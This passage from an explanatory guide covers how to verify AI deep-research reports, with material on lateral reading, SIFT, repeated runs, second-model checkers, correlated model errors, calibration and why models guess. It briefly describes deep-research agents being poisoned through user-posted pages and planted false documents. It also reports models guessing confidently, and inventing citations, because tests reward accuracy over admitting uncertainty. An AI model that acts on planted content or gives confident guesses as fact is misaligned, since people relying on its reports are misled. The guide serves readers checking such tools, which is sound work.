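| Instructions to corroborate evidence before using it | 37–57% |
| A second agent that rechecks the finished report claim by claim | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Users can add the instructions to their own requests, telling the agent to treat what it finds as unverified, base important claims on primary or independent sources, and qualify or drop claims with weak support. The combined defence worked best for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, it left the rate at 62%, slightly worse than either defence alone. Checks work better when they draw on different sources. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents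 again and take them as confirmation.

People write web pages to influence what others believe, and AI tools read those pages too. Caulfield's *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* mentions sites about the economics of the minimum wage that are fronts for the restaurant industry. People can also attack the tools themselves. Zhu and colleagues cite *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a 2026 study of attacks through pages that anyone can post to and that agents often retrieve. A forum comment is therefore weak support for a decisive claim, even when the report quotes it correctly.

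### How fact-checkers read

Professional fact-checkers evaluate an unfamiliar source by leaving the page to find out what others say about it, a habit known as lateral reading. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites and looked up social and political questions.

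One task involved the websites of the main professional body for American paediatricians and the American College of Pediatricians, a group that had broken away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many historians judged the sites by features such as fonts and footnotes, and some, unlike the fact-checkers, concluded that the breakaway group was the more reputable.

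In another task, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit in California. The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* reports that the fact-checkers quickly found credible information. They skimmed a page, then opened other sites in new tabs to learn about it. Students and historians tended to read vertically, staying on the page to look for clues.

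The fact-checkers also practised what the researchers call click restraint, which means they studied a list of search results before choosing which to open. Digital Promise, an education organisation, says they reached their conclusions more slowly, which seems to conflict with The Stanford Daily's account. Both could be right if the fact-checkers spent longer on the search results but saved time by opening fewer useless pages. The study's subtitle, *Reading Less and Learning More*, fits that explanation.

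MiddleWeb suggests that the historians went wrong because they were used to scholarly publishing, where several safeguards keep citations reliable. A deep-research report looks like scholarly writing but has none of those safeguards. Zhu and colleagues' agents made a similar mistake when they trusted documents that looked like papers.

The study is small and compares people who already had different skills, so it can't show how much an ordinary reader would gain by copying what the successful checkers did.

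### SIFT, and its revision for AI

Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to evaluate online information, turned this research into a short routine. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, sets out four steps:

- **Stop.** Ask whether you know the source and its reputation before reading on. Stop again if the checking drifts away from its purpose.
- **Investigate the source.** Spend about a minute finding out who published the page and what they want. A video on the benefits of milk may be accurate, but the viewer should know if the dairy industry made it.
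- **Find better coverage.** If the claim matters more than the page, leave the page and look for stronger sources and for what most experts think.
- **Trace the claim to its original context.** See whether the quotation, image or finding meant the same thing there.

The third step is the most useful for finding what an AI report omits, because a reader can spend an hour investigating the sources a tool selected without learning about the ones it left out.

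Caulfield has since drafted a version called "SIFT for AI", which he published in 2026. In the old version, people often began with whoever had shared a claim. He now thinks this is usually pointless, because most people who pass on claims online are only carrying them. He compares it to asking a postman about his knowledge of the oil industry because he delivered a leaflet about oil profits. The draft starts with the claim:

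- **Stop and get it in.** Enter the claim into an AI tool without worrying about the perfect prompt.
- **Investigate the evidence.** Ask for the evidence on each side.
- **Find better sources.** Ask for the most academic or most recent ones, and for information about any you don't recognise.
- **Track it down.** Leave the AI tool, open the sources and verify that it described them accurately.

In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield demonstrates the proposal's second step with a post that accused the bowling company Bowlero of destroying league play. Google's AI Mode at first largely repeated the post's argument. He then asked, "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play?" The new reply included a point in the company's favour, that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, while a league brings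 in about $50,000 over 36 weeks. Many of the reply's citations led to Reddit, so he advises tracing the $60,000 figure to its source before relying on it.

Asking for the evidence on both sides can also correct an answer that was wrong at first. Willison (2025) describes Caulfield's example of a photo said to show a woman called Shirley Slade. AI Mode usually identified the claim as misinformation but occasionally accepted it. When it was asked for the evidence for and against the claim, its answer was undecided at the start but firmly rejected the claim by the end.

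Caulfield reports that in more than a thousand tests, almost any neutral follow-up question improved the average answer, and questions about evidence helped most. He has not published those tests, which he graded with a program he built. Google funded some of the work behind the new version, which he calls a draft that still needs testing in classrooms. Asking for both sides takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying even though the evidence for it is weak, as long as the reader then checks the important points outside the tool.

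### A procedure for decisive claims

These methods can be combined into five steps for each decisive claim:

1. Search for the claim in neutral words.
2. Search for its denial.
3. Find out who disagrees and why.
4. Look for corrections and newer data.
5. Count independent origins instead of links.

Suppose the heat-pump report claims that a heat pump will cut the bills of a 1930s house by 20% with its present radiators. The owner could check this by searching for "heat pump running costs existing radiators field trial" rather than "how much do heat pumps save", because the first search specifies the kind of evidence they want and doesn't presuppose a saving.

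The search for a denial might be "heat pump higher bills old radiators". Somebody disagrees with almost every claim, so this search will nearly always find something, and the number of complaints means little. Comparing the results with those of the neutral search helps show whether the objection is common among people who have measured the savings or comes only from a few unhappy customers.

The third step is to separate the motive for an objection from the reason given for it. A boiler manufacturer has an interest in criticising heat pumps, just as the installer has an interest in praising them. If the manufacturer argues that old radiators are too small to heat a room with cooler water, the owner can still test that argument. When experts disagree, the owner needs to know which fact or assumption they disagree about and whether it applies to this house.

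For the fourth step, the owner can check the publisher's page for a correction or a later edition of the trial, and search for the trial's title with "correction" or "criticism". The owner also needs to recalculate the savings with current gas and electricity prices.

The last step is to note beside each source where its figure was first measured. The report might cite six pages for the 20% saving. Two newspapers, a blog and a government page all took the figure from the fifth page, a manufacturer's press release. The sixth describes a university's own measurements. The six pages therefore trace back to only two origins, a company that sells heat pumps and a university.

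DeepTRACE measures how many of its listed sources an answer needs, and it treats a source as unnecessary if other sources already support the same statements. It therefore doesn't distinguish a valuable second measurement from a copied press release.

Sources with different origins can also share a weakness. Two trials may have used the same houses or had the same sponsor. In Caulfield's *SIFT for AI*, students examine a study that people took as proof that chocolate improves memory. The paper's highlights mention flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. In a comment on his later work, Caulfield says he asked an AI tool whether the chocolate industry had funded a study. The tool found the paper's conflict-of-interest statement and answered no. The reader can check such an answer by reading the statement.

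If the owner finds contrary evidence through the five steps, such as a trial that found savings of only 5% with old radiators, they should ask whether it would change their choice.

### When the reader's own search misleads

A layperson's search can fail in the same ways as the tool's. Stanford News (2017) reports that even the historians and students who read laterally often searched poorly, for instance by not putting quotation marks around a phrase to find those exact words. These were academics and students at a leading university, so ordinary readers are unlikely to do better without practice.

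The open web also gives a partial view. Caulfield points out that much good journalism is now behind paywalls, so a free search may return mostly material that someone has paid to publish for free. A search can also mislead by returning copies of an error, such as the blog that mentioned the nonexistent McKinsey study that EY cited.

Finding no contrary evidence is therefore more reassuring when the search was likely to find any that existed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that serious evidence against a claim exists. If the reader's search would find it 70% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 11% (0.09/0.79). If the search would find it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 26% (0.24/0.94).

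This is a reason to search better, since accepting the report unchecked leaves the chance at 30%. In Caulfield's experience, students usually judge sources and claims fairly well once they have enough information, and their main difficulty is gathering it. He reports strong effects from two 45-minute lessons, although he is assessing his own teaching method. Practising on familiar subjects would help readers learn how often their searches miss something they know is there.

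A reader can also ask a librarian, who can suggest the technical terms that specialists use and give access to articles behind paywalls. A heating engineer can quickly identify what the report should have mentioned but didn't, which is what search engines are worst at finding. If the sources still conflict, the owner should treat the saving as unknown and ask whether the heat pump would be worth buying at the lowest credible estimate of the saving.

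## Checking with repeated runs, second models and automated verifiers

When a decisive claim is hard to check by hand, the reader can use AI for part of the checking. The owner of the 1930s house could send the heat-pump question to the same tool again and compare the two reports, or ask a second model to review the first report. An automated verifier could search the web for evidence on each claim. All of these cost much less than a heating engineer, but passing them can be very weak evidence that a report is correct. Steven Feldman told the court that his brief had gone through three rounds of AI review, yet 14 of its citations were invented.

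Agreement between two answers is good evidence when a mistake would probably have made them differ. Two runs will seldom invent the same figure for a house's heat demand, but if both copy it from the same installer's page, they will match even when the page is wrong.

### Running the same request again

For *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent one open-ended cybersecurity question to Google's deep-research tool ten times in April 2026. The typical report had about 5,300 words, named 162 different entities (such as companies, software products and hacking groups) and cited 79 web addresses.

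To compare two reports, the researchers divided the number of items that appear in both by the number of different items in the two together. This is the Jaccard measure:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If one heat-pump report cites pages a, b and c and another cites c, d and e, they share one page out of five and score 0.2. Across the 45 possible pairs of Google's reports, the median score was 0.12 for named entities and just over 0.01 for citations. At those scores, two reports of typical length, with 162 entities and 79 citations each, would share about 35 entities but only about two citations.

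Hacking groups and countries overlapped most across runs, probably because there are few well-known ones to name. Software products and attack techniques hardly overlapped. The tenth run still produced new names, so a second run is an easy way to find material missing from the first report.

Reports that cite different sources can still reach the same conclusion. Two heat-pump reports might cite different newspaper articles about the same field trial and both give a saving of 20%. One page can also have two addresses, which the measure counts as two sources. Pykälä and Kaski did not compare the reports' conclusions, and they tested only one product with one question. But their result means that checking every citation in one report leaves almost all of the next report's citations unchecked.

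In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent ten times on each of 20 questions with known answers. Two runs on the same question gave different answers 62% of the time, and only 24% of the answers were right.

Those two figures also suggest that agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is right. If a single run was right 24% of the time on average, two runs can both have been right at most 24% of the time. They agreed 38% of the time, so they agreed on a wrong answer at least 14% of the time, which is more than a third of the agreements.

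In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, the team added randomness to one step of the research at a time. Randomness in the first step changed the result more than randomness later. Drawing conclusions also added more variation than choosing search terms or summarising pages, so two runs can reach different conclusions from the same pages.

Citations in that experiment varied less than findings, the reverse of what happened with Google's tool. On a common scale, the overlap in content was similar, at about 24% for findings in that experiment and 21% for entities with Google's tool. But citations overlapped by 56% in the experiment and only about 2% with Google's tool. This is probably because Zhai and colleagues used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query, and their agent cited only six or seven pages per report. Google's tool chose its 79 from the live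 web.

### When repetition is informative

For several years, researchers have used repeated runs to detect hallucinations. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT (2023), which takes several answers from the same model and measures how consistent they are. Semantic entropy (2024) groups answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement, and measures how much the meanings vary. Both methods assume that hallucinated answers will vary more than accurate ones.

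*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether an answer that a model keeps repeating is likely to be correct. It used 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected by asking each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the repeated answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated itself less and was slightly more accurate.

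GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and answered from memory, so the 48% should not be applied to a current research tool, but the comparison between question types is more useful. On competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, how often an answer was repeated correlated more strongly with its correctness (0.31 to 0.59) than on the four-option questions (0.20 to 0.38). This may be because the same wrong answer is less likely to recur when there are many possible wrong answers than when there are only three.

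Agreement between models is especially informative for references, because there is almost no limit to the titles a model could invent. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), only 16.5% of the titles cited by only one model matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. A reference that two unrelated models give therefore probably exists, though it may not support the claim. Tools that search the web can also copy the same false reference, such as the nonexistent McKinsey study in EY's report. A program such as urlhealth can check directly whether a web address exists.

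The owner can ask for the decisive figure three times in separate sessions. If the heat demand comes back as 9,000, 12,000 and 17,000 kilowatt-hours, at least two of the three answers are wrong, and the figures are probably guesses. If it comes back as 12,000 each time, the next step is to check whether all three runs took it from the same page.

### The arithmetic of a second checker

A second model is useful if it accepts true claims much more often than false ones. Let e be the share of claims that are wrong, f the share of wrong claims the checker accepts, and t the share of true claims it accepts. The share of accepted claims that are wrong is then

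e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × t).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong and a checker accepts 95% of the true ones. The table compares a checker that finds its own evidence with one that reads the same pages as the original tool and so repeats most of its mistakes.

| | Finds its own evidence | Reads the same pages |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted, out of 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong claims accepted, out of 200 | 60 (30%) | 160 (80%) |
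| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | 7% | 17% |
| Share of rejected claims that are wrong | 78% | 50% |

The second checker lowers the risk only from 20% to 17%, and half of its objections are false alarms. Its verdicts are right 80% of the time, but a program that accepted every claim would be right just as often.

A checker may accept many wrong claims because it shares the original model's mistakes or because it is lenient with everything. *Verification Mirage* (2026) distinguishes these causes by having each model judge wrong answers from itself and from other models without knowing which model wrote them. Switching to another model helps with shared mistakes, but demanding evidence is the better remedy for leniency.

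Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If a second checker accepted 30% of wrong claims and 95% of true ones, and its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, the risk that an accepted claim is wrong would fall from 7% to 2.4%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the effect of correlated mistakes. The wrong claims that pass the first check are mostly ones that this kind of checker tends to miss. With a correlation of 0.3, a wrong claim that has passed once has a 51% chance of passing again, and the risk falls only to about 4%. If every checker of that kind misses certain errors, repeating the check will not remove them.

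Each extra check also rejects some true claims. After ten independent checks that each accept 95% of true claims, only about 60% of them would remain. Han tested the theory only on simulated data and concludes that changing the type of model or the source of evidence helps more than adding checks.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. Using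 two leading models therefore doesn't guarantee two independent opinions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test, found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote sometimes overruled correct answers. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the overlap, because a question often has one especially tempting wrong option, while a research report can be wrong in many more ways.

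Another measure of the overlap is the number of independent opinions a panel is equivalent to. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items; if their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test. The ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51, and varying the model family or the wording of the instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

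A panel of n equally correlated judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the panel of nine, ρ was 0.391. At that level, two models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, three to 1.7, and even an unlimited number to less than 2.6, so each extra model adds less than the one before.

Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the difficulties that pupils had in maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, pairs of models scored 0.76 to 0.78, but each model scored only 0.52 to 0.60 against the labels that human reviewers had settled on. Checking only whether the models agreed would have made the classifications look more reliable than they were.

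*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of models from different families was better at choosing right answers than repeated attempts by one model, although the errors the models shared limited the gain. Each model solved the problem without seeing the others' work, so asking a second model the original question can be a better test than showing it the first model's answer and asking whether it agrees.

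Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude at finding the errors.

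One researcher ran this experiment on software documents, and real errors in research reports may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Even so, the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so a review in which two good models find no errors would be weak grounds for signing a contract.

The errors that remain may also become harder to catch as models improve. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easy to spot. Strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake, and other models are more likely to accept the result.

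### DeepFact and the specialists

To measure how accurate an automated verifier is, researchers need a set of correct verdicts, which they usually get from human experts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such experts are at checking deep-research reports. The team, at Duke University and Amazon, recruited doctoral students who had published research in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote questions in their own specialty, received reports from OpenAI's tool, Gemini and an open-source system, and chose the three they felt most confident checking.

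The specialists judged about 40 claims per report, including hidden test claims whose answers the team already knew. The team made the false test claims by planting an error in a genuine sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The true ones were narrow statements, such as a single statistic, that the team had confirmed in the cited source. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

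Working alone, the human checkers got 60.8% of the 143 test claims right. They then saw an AI agent's verdicts and evidence wherever it disagreed with them, and ruled on each dispute. Over three rounds with increasingly strong agents, their score rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

The score mainly measures how well people spot planted errors, because most of the claims were false. The team planned for four false claims to every true one, and 120 of the 143 turned out to be false. Anyone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, more than the specialists scored in either of their first two rounds. The score therefore doesn't show how often a specialist is right about an ordinary report. Of the claims the team had not altered, 27% were unsupported.

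The specialists misjudged 56 of the 143 test claims. Only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of their mistakes were false claims they accepted. They therefore accepted between 28% and 47% of the 120 planted false claims, even though they knew the field and expected to be tested.

The published percentages for the first set of disputes can be turned back into numbers of claims:

| Specialist alone | AI agent | Claims | Specialist's final verdict |
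|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | Right on all 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | Right on 19, wrong on 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Right on 32, wrong on 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | Wrong on all 16 |

The specialists settled 51 of the 63 disputes correctly, or 81%. Because of the agent, they switched to a right answer 32 times and away from a right answer four times. Their main weakness, shown in the last row, was that nothing prompted the specialist to recheck an answer when the agent had made the same mistake.

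The specialists also spent less time on the three rounds of disputes (34.5% of their hours) than on the original checking (65.5%). Some of the improvement may come from rechecking the same claims several times, since no comparison group did so without an agent. There were also apparently only five specialists, since the test set had 15 reports and each specialist checked three.

### Accuracy and cost of automated verifiers

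The team used the resulting 621 verdicts to test several automated verifiers, including its own, DeepFact-Eval. That program uses the whole report as context, runs several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then runs detailed follow-up queries on each document before giving a verdict. Older verifiers such as SAFE and FIRE compare claims with short extracts from search results.

The table gives the published accuracy, cost and share of true claims accepted. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the final one shows how often an accepted claim would be wrong if 20% of a report's claims were wrong.

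| Verifier (model) | Accuracy | Cost per claim | True claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | n/a | 92% | about 20% | 5% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | $1.16 | 88% | about 24% | 6% |
| The same, five claims at a time | 77.9% | $0.30 | 88% | about 38% | 10% |
| The same, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 | 89% | about 44% | 11% |
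| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | 69.1% | $0.18 | 99% | about 78% | 16% |
| FIRE (GPT-4.1) | 58.5% | negligible | 58% | about 41% | 15% |
| SAFE (GPT-4.1) | 55.9% | negligible | 41% | about 20% | 11% |

The two checkers in the worked example resemble real ones. DeepFact-Eval accepts about a quarter of wrong claims, while GPT-Researcher, an ordinary research agent used as a checker, accepts more than three-quarters. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues attribute GPT-Researcher's result to its treating pages on the right topic as support for a claim. Deeper searching raised its cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy. About 61% of the claims in the test were true, so a program that accepted every claim would have been more accurate than both FIRE and SAFE.

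DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably somewhat inflated. Two versions of it raised disputes while the specialists were settling the verdicts, so it was later scored against answers it had helped to shape. On two older collections of claims, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, it agreed with the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. After the team rechecked the disagreements, those figures rose to 94.7% and 93.0%. But the team did not recheck the cases where the program and the label agreed, and some of those may also have been wrong.

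Checking a report of 60 claims would cost about $70 at $1.16 per claim, compared with $450 for professional annotators at the rate Niwa and colleagues paid. Checking ten claims at a time would reduce the cost to about $13 but miss nearly twice as many wrong claims. The prices date from December 2025, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5. The team has published the program's code, but most readers will find it easier to follow a similar method in an ordinary chatbot with search.

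### A procedure for using AI as a checker

For each decisive claim, the reader can:

1. Open a new session, with a different model of similar strength if possible.
2. Give it one claim at a time, with the qualifiers attached.
3. Ask for the exact passage that supports or contradicts the claim, and find that passage in the source.
4. Settle every disagreement personally, or ask someone qualified to do it.

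The evidence that a new session helps is mixed. In Song's experiment, Claude did only slightly better in a new session than in the conversation where it had written the text, and the difference could have been chance. But Han cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, though they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. A new session is easy to start, and the owner can paste in the claim as a sentence from an unnamed report.

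Checking claims one at a time has better support, because DeepFact-Eval accepted many more wrong claims when it checked them in groups. Each claim still needs its context, so the owner should ask: "Did this trial find a 20% cut in heating bills in houses that kept their old radiators? Quote the passage that shows it."

Asking the model for a quotation addresses the fault that let GPT-Researcher accept so much. The model can also invent a quotation, as the Louisiana lawyer discovered, so the reader has to search the page for the quoted words. If the model can't produce a passage, the claim remains unchecked.

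When the checker objects, the reader should investigate the objection. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI in economic theory, takes this approach because the checking model raised false alarms as well as real problems. Suppose the second model objects that the 20% saving applies only to houses with larger radiators, and quotes the trial. The owner can settle that by reading the quoted sentence in the trial. It is harder to settle a dispute over how much heat the old radiators can give off at a lower water temperature. Even the specialists in *DeepFact* ruled wrongly on about one dispute in five in their own fields, so the owner should put that question to the heating engineer.

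Even when a claim passes the check, the reader should still open its source if an error could cost thousands of pounds. A good checker would still leave about a 6% chance that the claim is wrong, which is an expected loss of £300 on a £5,000 decision.

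## Judging how much confidence a report deserves

The rule for deciding whether a check is worthwhile requires an estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong. A deep-research tool will give one if asked. If it gives 90% confidence that a heat pump will cut the owner's bills, the owner could put the chance of error at 10%. That estimate is reliable only if about nine in ten of the claims the tool marks at 90% turn out to be right.

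Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. You can't learn much about her calibration from one day's weather, or about an AI tool's from whether one claim is right.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose the owner asks the tool for its confidence in ten claims and then checks all ten. A reliability table groups the claims by stated confidence and compares it with the share that were right:

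| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points too high |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points too high |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points too low |

The tool's average confidence was 74% and 60% of its claims were right, so it was overconfident by 14 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18, or 18 points. This is more than 14 points because the gap in the 40% group, where the tool was too cautious, now adds to the total instead of offsetting some of the overconfidence in the other groups. ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it doesn't show which way a tool errs.

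The Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's stated confidence and its outcome (1 if the claim is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. A claim stated at 95% has a squared difference of 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score most. The ten claims score 0.259. Assigning 50% to every claim would have scored 0.25, so the owner would have done slightly better without the confidence figures.

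A tool that assigned 60% confidence to all ten claims would have had an ECE of zero, because 60% of them were right. But its numbers would not have helped the owner decide which claims to doubt. A third measure, the AUC, reveals this weakness. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The tool in the table scores 0.625, while the tool that always assigned 60% would score 0.5, the same as chance. Matsnev (2026) explains in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that AUC measures ranking, ECE measures calibration, and the Brier score reflects both.

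Ten claims are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to judge a tool. The first row has only four claims, so its accuracy could be 75% or 100% but not 95%, and even a perfectly calibrated tool would show a gap there.

### How overconfident models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan published in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

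One of the sets, LifeEval, shows this clearly because the researchers could calculate the true odds. They gave each model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a set number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the chance calculated from American life tables was 9.6%. People make the same error, and the simplest explanation is that accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder. A tool that has been reliable on easy questions about energy prices may therefore be far too confident on a hard one about old radiators.

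On LifeEval, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. All 11 date from before late 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) covers some newer ones, along with one human tester:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
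| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |

Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the calibration error halved but accuracy hardly changed, so calibration can improve without much change in what a model knows. The best models were about as well calibrated as the human tester, though one person is a weak comparison. The figures exclude questions a model refused to answer. The newest model in this table dates from early 2026, and later models may be better or worse.

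Results are much less encouraging on questions that need a long search. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) used a normalised form of ECE on xBench-DeepSearch, a test of multi-step research questions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.47, GPT-4o 0.39 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.36. Because these figures are normalised, they can't safely be compared directly with those above. The team's own research agent, built to attach a confidence score to each claim, scored 0.34, barely better than Claude. A report that gives a percentage for every claim may therefore be little better calibrated than one that doesn't.

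### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such answers to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. The team proves that, under simplified conditions, a model's error rate on such arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

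Later training should teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and state this rule in the question. The expected score from answering is then

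p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows what two models could expect from answering:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 75%, the first model should decline and the second should answer. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

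By the same arithmetic, skipping the £200 survey made sense for the owner only if the claim was more than 96% likely to be right.

One team examined ten popular tests of AI models. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. This matters because companies develop and choose models partly by their scores on such tests.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of their paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

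The *Nature* version also tests a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The published scores can be turned back into approximate shares of right, wrong and declined answers:

| Model | Right / wrong / declined | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
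| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that ranks its models by accuracy would have reason to leave it out.

When the researchers then told the models how the scoring worked, the models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right. A reader can add "answer only if you are more than 90% sure" to a request, but the answers that remain may still be right less than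 90% of the time.

### Objections, and what has changed since

Vempala, one of the researchers, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy on an ordinary test, but not how much of today's guessing comes from training models to do well on such tests. The *Nature* experiment doesn't show this either, because it changed the instructions rather than the training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained models with a reward for saying "I don't know", and a moderate reward reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

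Better scoring would not remove every error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that faulty data and basic limits on what models can learn guarantee some hallucination, and that current scoring makes it worse. This largely agrees with Kalai and colleagues' account of the first stage. Letting a model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing can still raise its score when the search fails.

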